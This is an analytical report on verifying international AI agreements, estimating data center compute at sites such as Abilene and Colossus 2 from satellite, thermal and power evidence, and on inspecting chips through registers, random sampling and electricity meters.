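The table below estimates computing capacity for all eight buildings from the lowest source, Epoch's choice and the highest source, using a peak PUE of 1.4. The power per chip comes from Colossus 2, where SpaceX disclosed about 210 megawatts for a cluster of 110,000 GB200 chips. That is 1.91 kilowatts per chip, or 2.18 after adding Epoch's 14% for other computing equipment. Epoch rates the cluster at 278,000 H100e, or 2.53 H100e per chip.

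| Step | Lowest source | Epoch's choice | Highest source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility power per building | 139 MW | 147 MW | 190 MW |
| Facility power, eight buildings | 1,112 MW | 1,176 MW | 1,520 MW |
| IT power | 794 MW | 840 MW | 1,086 MW |
| Chips | 365,000 | 386,000 | 499,000 |
| AI compute (H100e) | 920,000 | 980,000 | 1,260,000 |

Crusoe has disclosed that each building at Abilene holds 50,000 chips, so the chip count doesn't have to be estimated from power. The eight buildings hold 400,000 chips, or about 1.01 million H100e at 2.53 H100e per chip. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives 1.019 million H100e and 824 megawatts of IT power, or 103 megawatts per building. The middle column is therefore 2% too high on power and about 4% too low on compute.

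The close agreement between Epoch's compute figure and the 1.01 million is weaker evidence than it looks, because both start from Crusoe's number and were bound to match. If Crusoe had disclosed nothing, outsiders would have had only the table's range, which spans 134,000 chips, from 365,000 to 499,000. A declaration at either end would have been consistent with one of the six sources.

### How large the errors are

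Epoch's analysis suggests that an IT power estimate will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For an estimate of 824 megawatts, that range is about 590 to 1,150 megawatts. The cooling model did better where Epoch had reference values to compare it with, and its predictions were 77% to 118% of those values. However, Epoch tuned the model partly on the same data after larger errors at first, so it might do worse at an unfamiliar site. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a given cooling unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the prediction, depending on how the operator runs it.

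Colossus 2 is a better test because outsiders published estimates months before the company released its own figures. In August 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted 119 chillers, put the cooling capacity at roughly 200 megawatts and estimated that this would support about 110,000 GB200 chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* records 121 chillers in September and also gives 200 megawatts. SpaceX's prospectus, published in May 2026, listed approximately 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 megawatts. Epoch takes the 210 megawatts to cover only the servers, which implies 239 megawatts of total IT power, so the cooling estimate was about 16% too low. The chip estimate matched the prospectus, but its publisher, SemiAnalysis, sells data on the industry and may have had other information about the order.

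By June 2026 the campus was about four times as large. Epoch then estimated its IT power at about 850 megawatts from the cooling equipment and about 900 from the turbines, compared with 946 from the chip numbers in the prospectus. Half of those chips were part of what SpaceX had called the next phase of expansion. Epoch counted them as installed because the cooling and power to run them were in place. That is a reasonable inference, but it doesn't confirm that the chips were there.

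Outsiders can still expose a large exaggeration despite errors of this size. In January 2026, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt. Satellite imagery suggested the site had only 350 megawatts of cooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Even if the true cooling capacity were twice that estimate, the site could have supported no more than 700 megawatts.

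Understatement would be a greater concern for an agreement, and although larger campuses are easier to find, the same percentage error can hide more computing in them. Suppose the cooling estimate were the only evidence on Colossus 2, and the true capacity were 1.4 times the declared 1.112 million H100e. The extra 445,000 H100e would be within the method's ordinary error, yet it would equal almost nine clusters of the size that Executive Order 14110 required companies to report. The same percentage error on a cluster of 50,000 H100e would hide only 20,000.

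More evidence narrows the gap if analysts identify the equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, Epoch at first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers. Both have large fans, but a cooling tower removes much more heat because it evaporates water. The model therefore returned 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size, and Epoch later learned what the machines were. If the estimate had been plausible, Epoch would have had less reason to check it.

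### Installed equipment and running equipment

Epoch's most instructive error was counting buildings at Abilene as operational too early. In early April 2026 it estimated that four buildings were working, with about 0.6 gigawatts of facility power. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in an image from March 24, and the completion date for Building 4 in a regulatory filing had already passed. But on April 22 Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational at Abilene, which matched only two buildings. Epoch AI's *Changelog* for that day records a reduction to two buildings and about 0.3 gigawatts of facility power, and a delay from July to November for Buildings 7 and 8.

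The equipment count was correct and the chillers were in place, but not all the computers inside were working yet. The only external hint was that fewer cars were parked beside Buildings 3 and 4 than beside the first two. A finished shell can stand for months without chips, so an outside estimate of installed capacity is best read as an upper limit on what the site can run.

The present figure of 1.019 million H100e also includes some guesswork. In September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts, to its customer. Epoch added the last two from November 1 by comparing Building 8 with Building 3. Building 8 looked in March the way Building 3 had looked the previous September, and Epoch allowed seven months from that stage to operation in its note. Epoch's log now lists Building 3 as starting in late May, which lengthens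 the interval to eight months and would move Building 8's date to late November. So a quarter of the campus's listed compute, about 255,000 H100e, depends on an assumption about the pace of construction.

Forecasts of when a campus will reach a given power can be off by months. In its November 2025 launch announcement, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to pass a gigawatt of facility power in February 2026 and Abilene to do so in July. In early April, Colossus 2 had 490 megawatts of IT power, or about 690 megawatts of facility power at a PUE of 1.4. Abilene's six buildings had about 880 megawatts in September. So an inspector who found that a state had missed its declared completion date by four months would learn very little about its honesty.

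Companies' own construction dates can be unreliable. Khazna, a data center builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures of its 100-megawatt site in Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists' guide compares this with an image from April 3 that shows large parts of the foundations still missing. The metal frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it also moved the opening from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for the initial phase. Satellites are best at tracking construction, since the changes are large and slow and old images remain available for comparison.

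Heat gives more direct evidence that a building is running. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone survey of a 50-megawatt building in Vineland that had a reported startup date of October 2025. Cooling units covered the roof, so the data center would have looked finished in an ordinary photograph. But the units were uniformly cold, and SynMax, which sells this kind of monitoring, concluded that the building was not yet operating.

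Thermal satellites can help with this estimate. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, which should be enough for useful detail on buildings, according to the Federation's guide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) says that staying within a narrow temperature range all day may be another sign of a working data center, because its chips and cooling run constantly.

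A thermal image that shows no heat proves only that the equipment was off at that moment. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* cites a report by The Information that Abilene went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of power and cooling problems. An observer who looked on one of those days would have wrongly concluded that the first buildings had never started. Outsiders would need a long series of thermal images or the campus's electricity records to measure how much it runs.

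### Counting the turbines at Colossus

The clearest case of outsiders checking an operator's equipment involved gas turbines. xAI began installing turbines at Colossus 1 in the summer of 2024 to generate electricity on site. That August, the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which represents local groups opposed to the pollution, asked the county health department for any permits and learned there were none. According to SELC's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, the company applied in January 2025 for permission to run 15 turbines.

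Aerial photographs SELC released in April 2025 showed 35 turbines. The mayor of Memphis replied that only 15 were running. SELC then commissioned a second flight with a thermal camera, and the images from April 24 showed more than 30 running. After SELC gave notice in June that it intended to sue, xAI removed the turbines that its application didn't cover, and on July 2 the county approved a permit for 15. The Federation's guide reports 12 in a satellite image from October.

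The guide gives a different legal history, in which xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024 and only the other 20 were in violation. SELC's timeline shows no permit for any of the turbines before July 2025, and it is probably the better account because it includes the dated records request. SELC was a party to the dispute, but the turbines are visible in the photographs, so the count doesn't depend on SELC's word.

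A treaty inspector would have to do the same kind of work on a larger scale. The photographs showed how many machines were present, and the thermal images tested a statement about how many were in use. The thermal check took only about two weeks. Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules* describes a similar check in January 2026, when a thermal drone recorded turbines running without a permit at the Southaven plant that powers Colossus 2.

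However, the Memphis turbines were unusually easy to observe, partly because turbines stand outdoors and blow out very hot gas, while chips sit under a roof. The flights also took place in a country where a law center can hire an airplane and fly over a rival's property. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, observe that a state can deny overflight to aircraft, so observers watching an uncooperative government would depend on satellites. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that countries follow the START nuclear treaties by promising not to interfere with each other's observation and exchanging data to make the images easier to interpret.

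### What the roof conceals

Outside observation can establish that a large campus exists, roughly how much power it can use and roughly when each building was finished. This is enough to check the location and power entries in a declaration and to bound the compute entry. It reveals much less about the number and type of chips, who is using them and for what.

Even deciding which buildings on a known campus contain AI chips can require inside information. Until April 2026, Epoch put the planned capacity of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio at 1.2 million H100e. An industry expert familiar with the project then explained that five of the data centers were not the ones Meta had refitted with 129,000 H100s, and that the first of the site's tent-like buildings was not for AI. Epoch removed all six buildings and cut the total to 1.0 million. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI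 Development* also doubts that satellites can distinguish AI data centers from others. A single-purpose campus like Abilene mostly avoids this problem, because there is no reason to think any of its eight matching buildings is an ordinary data center.

Outsiders can sometimes see part of a building's interior before the roof goes on. The Federation's guide suggests that images of the foundations may show how many rows of racks the builder has planned. This resembles the first stage of design information verification, and is one reason to start collecting images of a campus as soon as the land is cleared. But the builder can change the layout later, and a row of racks can hold chips of any generation.

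A campus shows almost no physical sign of who is using it. When Anthropic took over Colossus 1 from SpaceX's own teams, the chillers did not have to change. Workloads are nearly as hard to identify. Wasil and colleagues propose using a data center's measured energy use to estimate how many operations it performs, which might reveal that a site was much larger than its owner had declared. They expect such coarse measurements to catch only large violations, and a total would not show what the operations were for.

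Outside images are therefore probably most useful for deciding where inspectors should go and what they should ask. The IAEA already uses satellite images to evaluate what states tell it and to plan inspections. Baker and colleagues also consider images most useful for finding hidden AI data centers when the verifier can then inspect the suspect site.

### Small and ordinary buildings

All of these methods depend on large equipment outside the building, so they work less well at smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten examine this decline by looking at cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100e needs about 10 megawatts and could fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square meters, but it would still need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of 18,500 square meters or less have cooling towers, compared with 43% of larger ones,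 so a tall array of towers beside a modest building would look odd.

At 1,000 H100e, the cooling no longer looks unusual, because the site can use air-cooled chillers of the kind found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100 H100e, everything fits into a 12-meter shipping container, and the cooling resembles the packaged air conditioners on 43% of American commercial buildings.

The experimental evidence for this threshold is limited but consistent with it. Joshua Clymer built an automatic classifier for satellite images. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that level, the largest of which used 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100e relies on this single analysis, and that an intelligence agency might do better. Recognizing known data centers also doesn't establish how many factories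 and cold-storage warehouses the classifier would flag by mistake across a whole country.

Electricity records have the same weakness, because cryptocurrency mines and many industrial plants draw a high, steady load day and night, as data centers do. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 American cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts, some of them as large as 500 megawatts. For a 100-kilowatt site, the possible matches include millions of ordinary commercial customers.

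Sites under the 10-megawatt limit can also hold more computing power as chips improve. Colossus 1 provides about 810 H100e per megawatt of IT power, and the newer Colossus 2 provides about 1,180. A site just too small for satellites to recognize could therefore hold about 45% more compute with the newer chips.

Even a large data center isn't always recognizable from outside. Epoch's cooling model doesn't cover Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious external fans. Wasil and colleagues list ways to hide a data center deliberately, including putting it underground, pumping its heat into a large body of water, or placing it inside a power plant, where heavy electrical equipment is expected. These measures would be expensive for a gigawatt campus, which uses as much electricity as a city and has to get rid of the resulting heat, but much cheaper for a site of 10 or 20 megawatts.

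## Counting the chips inside a very large site

Inspectors who can enter a campus don't have to infer the number of chips from the cooling equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* outlines a procedure that needs no new technology. The operator keeps a register of every AI chip and its location, and inspectors check a random sample of the registered chips to confirm they are there. Between visits, cameras watch the chips, and both sides monitor the gates where equipment enters and leaves. The paper estimates that physical counts could be ready in under a year and monitored gates in under two, if governments agreed to let inspectors in.

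It also suggests moving AI chips into a small number of data centers, without changing who owns the chips, so that fewer buildings would need this level of monitoring. The amount of work this would save varies a lot between parts of an inspection.

### Checking the building against its plans

Checking a sample of registered chips can reveal that some are missing, but it can't detect unregistered chips running in a room the inspectors have never seen. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest borrowing design information verification from nuclear safeguards. Inspectors would visit during construction to check that the data center had no hidden rooms for undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues class this among several supplementary methods that are too limited or too easy to evade for a verifier to rely on alone.

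At a very large site, a room used to hide chips could be fairly small. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1.112 million H100s (H100e), or about 440,000 physical chips if all of them are equivalent to the site's GB200s. At 72 chips per rack, they would fill about 6,100 racks. One percent of that capacity, about 11,000 H100e, would take up only 61 racks, which could fit in a side room. But those racks would need about 9.5 megawatts of power and pipes to carry away the heat, so inspectors would probably do better to trace every large cable and coolant pipe to the racks it serves than to measure walls in search of hidden rooms.

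The IAEA's most ambitious design check has been at Rokkasho, a plant in northern Japan meant to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, report that the agency started preparing in 1987 and found that it could not verify every relevant feature. Inspectors ranked the features by importance, checked the top ones completely and took small random samples of the rest. They judged that slightly fewer than 100 of the plant's hundreds of vessels mattered for safeguards. Just before workers permanently closed the radioactive cells, inspectors rechecked a random selection of the equipment inside. A laser scanner also recorded the layout in three dimensions, so that a later scan could reveal changes.

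A data center should be much easier to inspect than a nuclear facility, because its halls don't have to be sealed against radiation and inspectors can return to any of them. Repeating the same building layout also helps. At Abilene, inspectors could learn the layout of one building and look for departures from it in the other seven, whereas eight cloud buildings from different years might have eight different layouts.

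The main problem at Tokai, an older Japanese reprocessing plant, was that the IAEA got involved late. It had little or no say in the plant's early design, and the 28-item improvement plan it began in 1987 took about ten years. Ehinger and Johnson describe adding data lines for inspectors to a finished plant as nearly impossible. Colossus 2 and Abilene have also gone up without any agreement in force, so inspectors would have missed the construction stage. They could still open walls and trace cables, which is slow but feasible in a building that people can enter safely.

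At a campus built in stages, inspectors could verify each hall before the operator fills it, but construction delays could make this a long commitment. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026), the completion date of Japan's Rokkasho nuclear fuel reprocessing plant has moved back 27 times and is now the end of March 2027.

### When one percent is too much

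An accounting method with a 1% error would be good enough for most ordinary data centers. It would leave 200 H100e in doubt at a site with 20,000, but about 11,000 at Colossus 2. That is within the "thousands of high-end chips" that Baker and colleagues use as their threshold for large-scale AI work.

Nuclear inspectors have had this problem for decades. According to *Global Fissile Material Report 2008*, the Rokkasho plant at its design capacity would process 800 tons of used fuel a year, containing about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium. An overall measurement uncertainty of 1% would be 80 kilograms, ten times the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

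Being sure that someone has taken plutonium requires a larger gap still. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the formula that the IAEA once used for the smallest loss it could expect to detect from the accounts:

E = 3.29 × σ × A

Here σ is the relative measurement uncertainty and A is the amount of plutonium that passes through the plant between stocktakes. The factor of 3.29 comes from requiring a 95% chance of detecting a loss while accepting a 5% false alarm rate. Assuming an uncertainty of 1% and one stocktake a year, Marvin Miller of MIT calculated in 1990 that E would be 246 kilograms at Rokkasho, enough for more than 30 bombs. The IAEA therefore uses additional safeguards at such plants, including cameras, continuous monitoring and random sampling of the process.

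The uncertainty is large because plutonium moves through the plant as a liquid or powder and some of it gets stuck. Lyman describes a fuel factory at Tokaimura in Japan where about 69 kilograms of plutonium were unaccounted for by 1994. Powder had built up inside the equipment, and the instruments for measuring it in place were accurate only to about 15%. The operator shut the plant down, cleaned out or replaced the equipment at a cost of $100 million, and announced in November 1996 that the unaccounted-for amount was below 10 kilograms.

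Chips do not have this problem. Each chip is a separate object that can carry its own number, so 440,000 of them can be counted exactly, however large the building is. If the register lists a chip in a certain rack and it isn't there, the inspector can ask the operator to produce it. There is no measurement error to dispute, although the register may be wrong.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors would not have to check every chip. Suppose a site should hold N chips and d of them are missing. A check of one randomly chosen entry in the register has a d/N chance of landing on a missing chip. After n checks, the chance of having found at least one is approximately:

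1 − (1 − d/N)ⁿ

If 1,000 chips are missing from a campus of 1.1 million, inspectors need about 3,294 checks to have a 95% chance of detecting at least one missing chip. If the same chips were spread evenly over 55 sites and one site had lost 1,000, inspectors would need only 59 checks at each site, because the missing chips would be a much larger share of that site's stock.

| | One campus | 55 smaller sites |
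|---|---|---|
| Chips at each site | 1,100,000 | 20,000 |
| Share missing where 1,000 have gone | 0.09% | 5% |
| Checks per site | 3,294 | 59 |
| Checks in total | 3,294 | 3,245 |
| Sites to visit | 1 | 55 |

Concentrating the chips in fewer sites saves inspectors 54 journeys, along with the access agreements, cameras and guarded perimeters that 54 more sites would need, but the total number of checks is almost the same.

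The campus in this example has as many chips as Colossus 2 has H100e. Counting physical chips instead doesn't change the number of checks needed if the missing share is the same. Finding a loss of 400 chips from a stock of 440,000 also takes 3,294 checks. Larger losses take far fewer checks to find, and if 1% of the chips were missing, 299 would be enough at a site of any size. A loss too small to distinguish from measurement error at Rokkasho would thus take a few hundred scans to find at Colossus 2.

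Experience with reprocessing plants also suggests that inspection work doesn't shrink in proportion to the size of the site. A small plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, handled around 30 tons of fuel a year, yet Ehinger and Johnson report that it needed inspectors on duty or on call around the clock. Rokkasho is designed to handle about 27 times as much, which calls for a bigger team, but not one 27 times as large. Ehinger and Johnson also saw an advantage in Karlsruhe's small size, because inspectors could more easily learn their way around and notice anything unusual.

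The calculation assumes, among other things, that the sample is random, so inspectors have to choose the chips themselves and reveal their choice only after the operator has stopped moving equipment. They also have to sample single chips scattered across the halls instead of scanning all 72 chips in each rack they visit. This takes more walking, but it works whether the missing chips are spread across many racks or concentrated in a few. Scanning 45 whole racks would be enough if the 1,000 missing chips came from 1,000 different racks. But if a cheat had replaced 14 whole racks with dummies, inspectors would have to scan about 2,900 of the campus's 15,300 racks to have the same 95% chance of detecting the fraud.

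The comparison with 55 sites also assumes that all the missing chips came from one of them. If the cheater took about 18 from each site instead, the same 3,245 checks would still have roughly a 95% chance of finding a gap. Visiting every site matters more. If inspectors visited only ten of the 55 sites, chosen at random, and all 1,000 missing chips came from one site, their chance of finding a gap would fall to about 17%.

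Finally, sampling depends on an accurate register. If clerks had recorded the wrong location for one chip in a thousand, a sample of 3,294 would turn up about three mismatches, the same number to expect if 1,000 chips were missing. Inspectors would have to follow up every mismatch, and careless records could produce enough of them to hide a theft. But each mismatch concerns a particular chip, which the operator should be able to find within hours.

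Inspectors should also sample in the other direction by choosing chips on the floor and looking them up in the register. This finds unregistered chips in the known halls, and the same formula applies. It cannot find chips in a hidden room, so the design check has to come first.

### Whether a serial number proves anything

The weakest assumption in counting chips by serial number is that each number belongs to only one chip. An operator who has sent 1,000 chips elsewhere could replace them with cheap or broken ones and copy the serial numbers onto those. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that "basic serial numbers are not adversarially robust", meaning that a state could fake them.

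To read the number printed on a chip in a liquid-cooled server, an inspector might have to stop the machine and take it apart, because a metal plate covers the chip. Software can report the number without this, but the software belongs to the party under inspection.

The paper's stronger option is a secret cryptographic key inside each chip. The inspector sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it, and the inspector checks the signature against the register. Nvidia's H100 already has such a key, but outsiders cannot be sure how well it would resist a state that had the chip in its laboratory. If the state extracted the key, a different chip could give the right answer. A chip in another building might also answer over the network, so inspectors would want to disconnect the rack before the test. Inspectors could instead identify a chip by tiny physical variations from its manufacture,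 which are very hard to copy. The paper estimates that reliable chip identification will take one to three years and notes that existing chips might need to be modified or replaced.

Sampling can still work if inspections miss some fake chips, but it requires more checks. If a fake chip passed half of all inspections, the campus would need about 6,600 checks instead of 3,294. If fakes always passed, sampling would not detect them, however many checks were made.

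Good identification would also mostly prevent "borrowing", in which an operator moves chips between sites to hide a shortfall from inspectors. A borrowed chip would have the wrong identity for its new rack, whereas one kilogram of plutonium can stand in for another. Inspectors would therefore not have to check 55 sites on the same day, which reduces the campus's advantage.

Seals and cameras reduce how often inspectors have to repeat this work. A seal on a rack shows whether anyone has opened the rack since the last check. Baker and colleagues point out that data centers already have security cameras, and suggest that inspectors could use tamper-evident ones, as the IAEA does, and review the footage on site. One campus needs thousands of seals, about as many as 55 smaller sites with the same number of racks, but it has far fewer entrances to watch.

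### What the electricity meter adds

A power meter measures the electricity used by every room on its circuit, including hidden ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes comparing the power a site uses with the power its declared chips should use. An unexplained excess could mean the site has undeclared chips.

At campus scale, this comparison is crude. By Epoch AI's rule of 60 to 80% of capacity, the computers at Colossus 2 would draw 568 to 757 megawatts on average. If the declared chips averaged 60% but the operator claimed 80%, the difference of 189 megawatts could run about 220,000 undeclared H100e at full power. This is 20 times the 1% that looked worrying before.

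Inspectors could narrow the range by asking the operator to idle every declared chip in one hall for a few minutes and checking what still drew power. Interrupting a hall would be expensive, but occasional tests at short notice would be enough. Metering each building separately would also help. At Abilene, a 1% error on one building is about one megawatt, or roughly 1,300 H100e. The plan for Rokkasho similarly divides the plant into five material balance areas. Random errors in the separate accounts would partly cancel out when inspectors added the accounts together, but an error common to every meter would not.

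The comparison works best where all the chips are alike, as they nearly are at Abilene. According to the paper, it becomes difficult when a data center mixes older and newer chips, or AI chips with ordinary computers. A mixed-use facility is close to the worst case, but a campus can have this problem too, as Colossus 1 does with its three types of chip. The inspectors also have to own the meters, or at least be able to test them, and the meters have to cover any generators on the site.

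### Chips that come and go

A register is hardest to check while it is changing. Abilene's growth in 2026 works out to about 600 racks a month, or 20 a day if deliveries had been even. A team at the gate could record each rack and follow it to its place. If the same growth were spread over dozens of sites, each gate would need a team, or at least reliable cameras.

Repairs are a bigger problem, because they give an operator a legitimate reason to remove chips. A dishonest operator could declare working chips broken and ship them out with the scrap. Suppose, for illustration, that a campus with 440,000 chips replaces 5% of them a year. About 60 old chips would leave every day, so 1,000 missing chips would amount to less than 17 days of ordinary repairs.

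Ehinger and Johnson explain that plutonium in waste stays under IAEA safeguards until the operator has made it practically irretrievable, for example by sealing it in glass. At Tokai, the operator didn't treat the leftover fuel casings this way, so they remained under safeguards even after leaving the plant's main accounts. A broken chip could likewise stay on the register, in a sealed store, until an inspector has seen it crushed.

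Inspectors need to check the inventory as of a fixed time. At Tokai, the operator had to declare where all the material was at an agreed cutoff time, and inspectors had a limited period to verify it. A data center operator could freeze deliveries and repairs while inspectors drew and checked their sample. The chips could keep working, as long as inspectors could identify them without switching them off.

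For large reprocessing plants that were already operating without safeguards, the *Global Fissile Material Report 2008* proposes six to eight random, short-notice inspections a year, supported by continuous monitoring and a full annual stocktake. A similar schedule would suit campuses that are already running. At a single campus, each visit could sample from the whole stock of chips. Inspecting 55 sites as often would take 330 to 440 visits a year.

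### Several tenants in one hall

Counting chips reveals less than examining how they are used. Baker and colleagues consider declarations of ownership much less sensitive than declarations of use, which would cover models and algorithms. A list of data centers might help an enemy choose targets, but they note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

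The inspection can still reveal more than the final count. Cameras may record how a developer connects its machines, and power readings can show when it starts a large job. At Colossus 2, the owner also competes with its tenants. If SpaceX employees escorted inspectors through Anthropic's halls, Anthropic might reasonably want its own people present and object to SpaceX keeping the footage.

Baker and colleagues recommend that representatives of the inspected party accompany inspectors at all times, as in nuclear arms control. At the Rokkasho plant, the most sensitive design documents could stay on site in a controlled room, under both IAEA and state seals. Inspectors could often verify a secret part of the design indirectly, by watching tests and examining the equipment around it. A campus could use the same arrangements for each tenant if its tenants had separate halls.

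Separate halls are rarely possible in a cloud region, because customers share the machines. Permission may be simpler to get there, since the provider owns all the chips and their identities don't reveal who is renting them. But a selected chip may be in the middle of a customer's work, with that customer's data in memory. If the provider could postpone the check until the chip was free, it would have time to replace a fake. A short deadline for clearing the machine would limit this risk, but would inconvenience the customer.

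The hardest case is a mixed-use facility where tenants keep their own equipment in locked cages. Inspectors would need access to every cage to sample the whole building, and if a tenant refused, the landlord could not supply the missing count. This problem has not arisen at Colossus 2 so far because SpaceX owns the hardware and can open the racks, whoever is renting them.

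## Telling training from other work on a single-developer campus

A developer with a campus to itself can still use it for several kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its computing in 2025 about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D). In 2024, R&D had the larger share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for R&D that year and $1.8 billion on computing for inference, based on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed to investors.

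The final training runs that produced OpenAI's released models accounted for only 9.6% of its R&D compute spending, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. Final runs, which are what most people have in mind when they talk about limiting training, therefore made up roughly 7% of OpenAI's total compute spending in 2024. Their share of computing operations may be somewhat higher, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often. The paper found a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese developers, with final runs accounting for 12.3% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

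These are company totals, and a single campus can look different. SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 while Anthropic was expected to use Colossus 1 mainly for inference. A campus's use can also change quickly. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic has built software that assigns its work to different chips at different cloud providers. A developer with similar software could move training onto a campus and inference off it without changing anything visible from outside.

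### Rules that need only a chip count

Whether this matters depends on the rule. A cap on computing capacity applies however a developer uses its chips, so an accurate count is enough to check it. Most of the rules that Baker and colleagues give as examples require more:

| Rule | What inspectors have to establish |
|---|---|
| Cap on computing capacity | The number and type of chips |
| Limit on the size of a training run | Which jobs changed which model, and how much computing they used |
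| Safety tests before wide release | That the tested model is the one serving users |
| Halt to work on a dangerous model | That nobody is developing it further or serving it widely |
| Limits on military models | What data the developer used for training |

A capacity cap can restrict training indirectly, but only crudely. Suppose an agreement limits any training run to 10²⁷ operations. The Abilene campus can perform about 2 × 10²¹ operations per second, and at a quarter of that speed it would reach the limit in:

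10²⁷ ÷ (0.25 × 2 × 10²¹ × 86,400) ≈ 23 days

To keep a developer from reaching the limit within a year, the agreement would have to cap its capacity at about 64,000 H100e, or 6% of Abilene. That would also prevent the developer from serving most of its users. States that want to limit training without shrinking the rest of the industry therefore need a way to check workloads.

Three of Baker and colleagues' four verification goals apply to a declared campus. Suppose a developer declares that two buildings trained a certain model in March and the other six served customers. Inspectors could confirm the model's origin by rerunning parts of the training on chips that both sides trust, and then test whether the model meets the rules. They would also have to account for the rest of the campus's computing, since a developer could describe one training run accurately and leave out another. An unexplained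 10% of Abilene's capacity could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in about 230 days.

### Reinforcement learning

Training is getting harder to define because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the system adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. The model produces these attempts, called rollouts, through inference.

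Rollouts take up much of the training time. *RollPacker* (2025) reports that, on one task graded by another model, rollouts took 71% of the time, grading 7% and adjusting the model 22%. *SortedRL* (2026) reports a similar share, 70%, when answers can run to 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The share was lower, at 49% and 58%, in two smaller-scale tests in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026).

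An agreement would have to settle whether rollouts, the outputs a model generates during reinforcement learning, count toward a training limit. If only weight updates counted, a developer that divided its chip-hours between rollouts and updates as in *RollPacker* could use about 4.5 times the limit in total. If rollouts counted too, inspectors would have to distinguish them from answers to customers, even though developers use the same inference software for both.

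Inference and training can run in separate buildings. *ReFlow* (2026) describes a shift toward systems that generate rollouts and adjust the model in parallel on separate hardware. Seven of Abilene's buildings could run only inference while the eighth used their output to train a model.

Network traffic might still reveal the rollouts. Answers to customers leave the campus, while rollouts go to the chips that adjust the model. The chips producing rollouts also need a fresh copy of the model after every update or every few updates, whereas a model that serves customers can stay the same for much longer. I think a rule that counts rollouts would need checks on the traffic between buildings as well as on the chips.

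### Measuring the electricity

In conventional training on many chips, the chips calculate at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and repeat this cycle about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a data center's electricity supply and developed a method that follows this cycle even when its timing drifts. Using five-minute recordings with at least two readings a second, they detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms on 1% of the recordings without a large run.

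They also tried eight ways to hide training. Only one defeated the method. Varying the amount of work in each cycle by an extreme amount hid up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, though over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale training, this disguise also required 93 to 267% more computing to get an equally good model. At that rate, a run that would normally take 23 days at Abilene would take 44 to 84.

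Inspectors using this method need to trust only their own meter, which they can clamp onto an existing cable and seal. The main weakness is that the results come from simulated power data, in which one job accounted for 90% of the peak computing load. That might be true of a building devoted to one large run, but probably not of a whole campus divided among inference and many experiments. Inspectors would therefore want a meter on each building or hall, which is fairly simple at Abilene. In a shared cloud region, even a single hall may have no dominant job.

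The method also detects any regular cycle of the right length, so other kinds of computing can trigger it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation or financial modeling. A developer has little reason to run either on a dedicated AI campus, but both are ordinary uses of a public cloud.

### Comparing the work with recorded signatures

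A sensor on an individual chip gives more detail. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. Part of the recording served as a reference for the declared work, inference and idling. A statistical model learned the pattern of this reference, without any examples of training workloads, and then flagged anything different.

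The model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second recordings of training, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson also hid short bursts of training between stretches of inference, and the monitor detected all 188 of them with a median delay of three seconds. This suggests that a probe could detect reinforcement learning updates on a chip that alternates between rollouts and updates, although Kimpson didn't test that. It presumably wouldn't flag a chip that only produced rollouts, since that chip would be doing inference.

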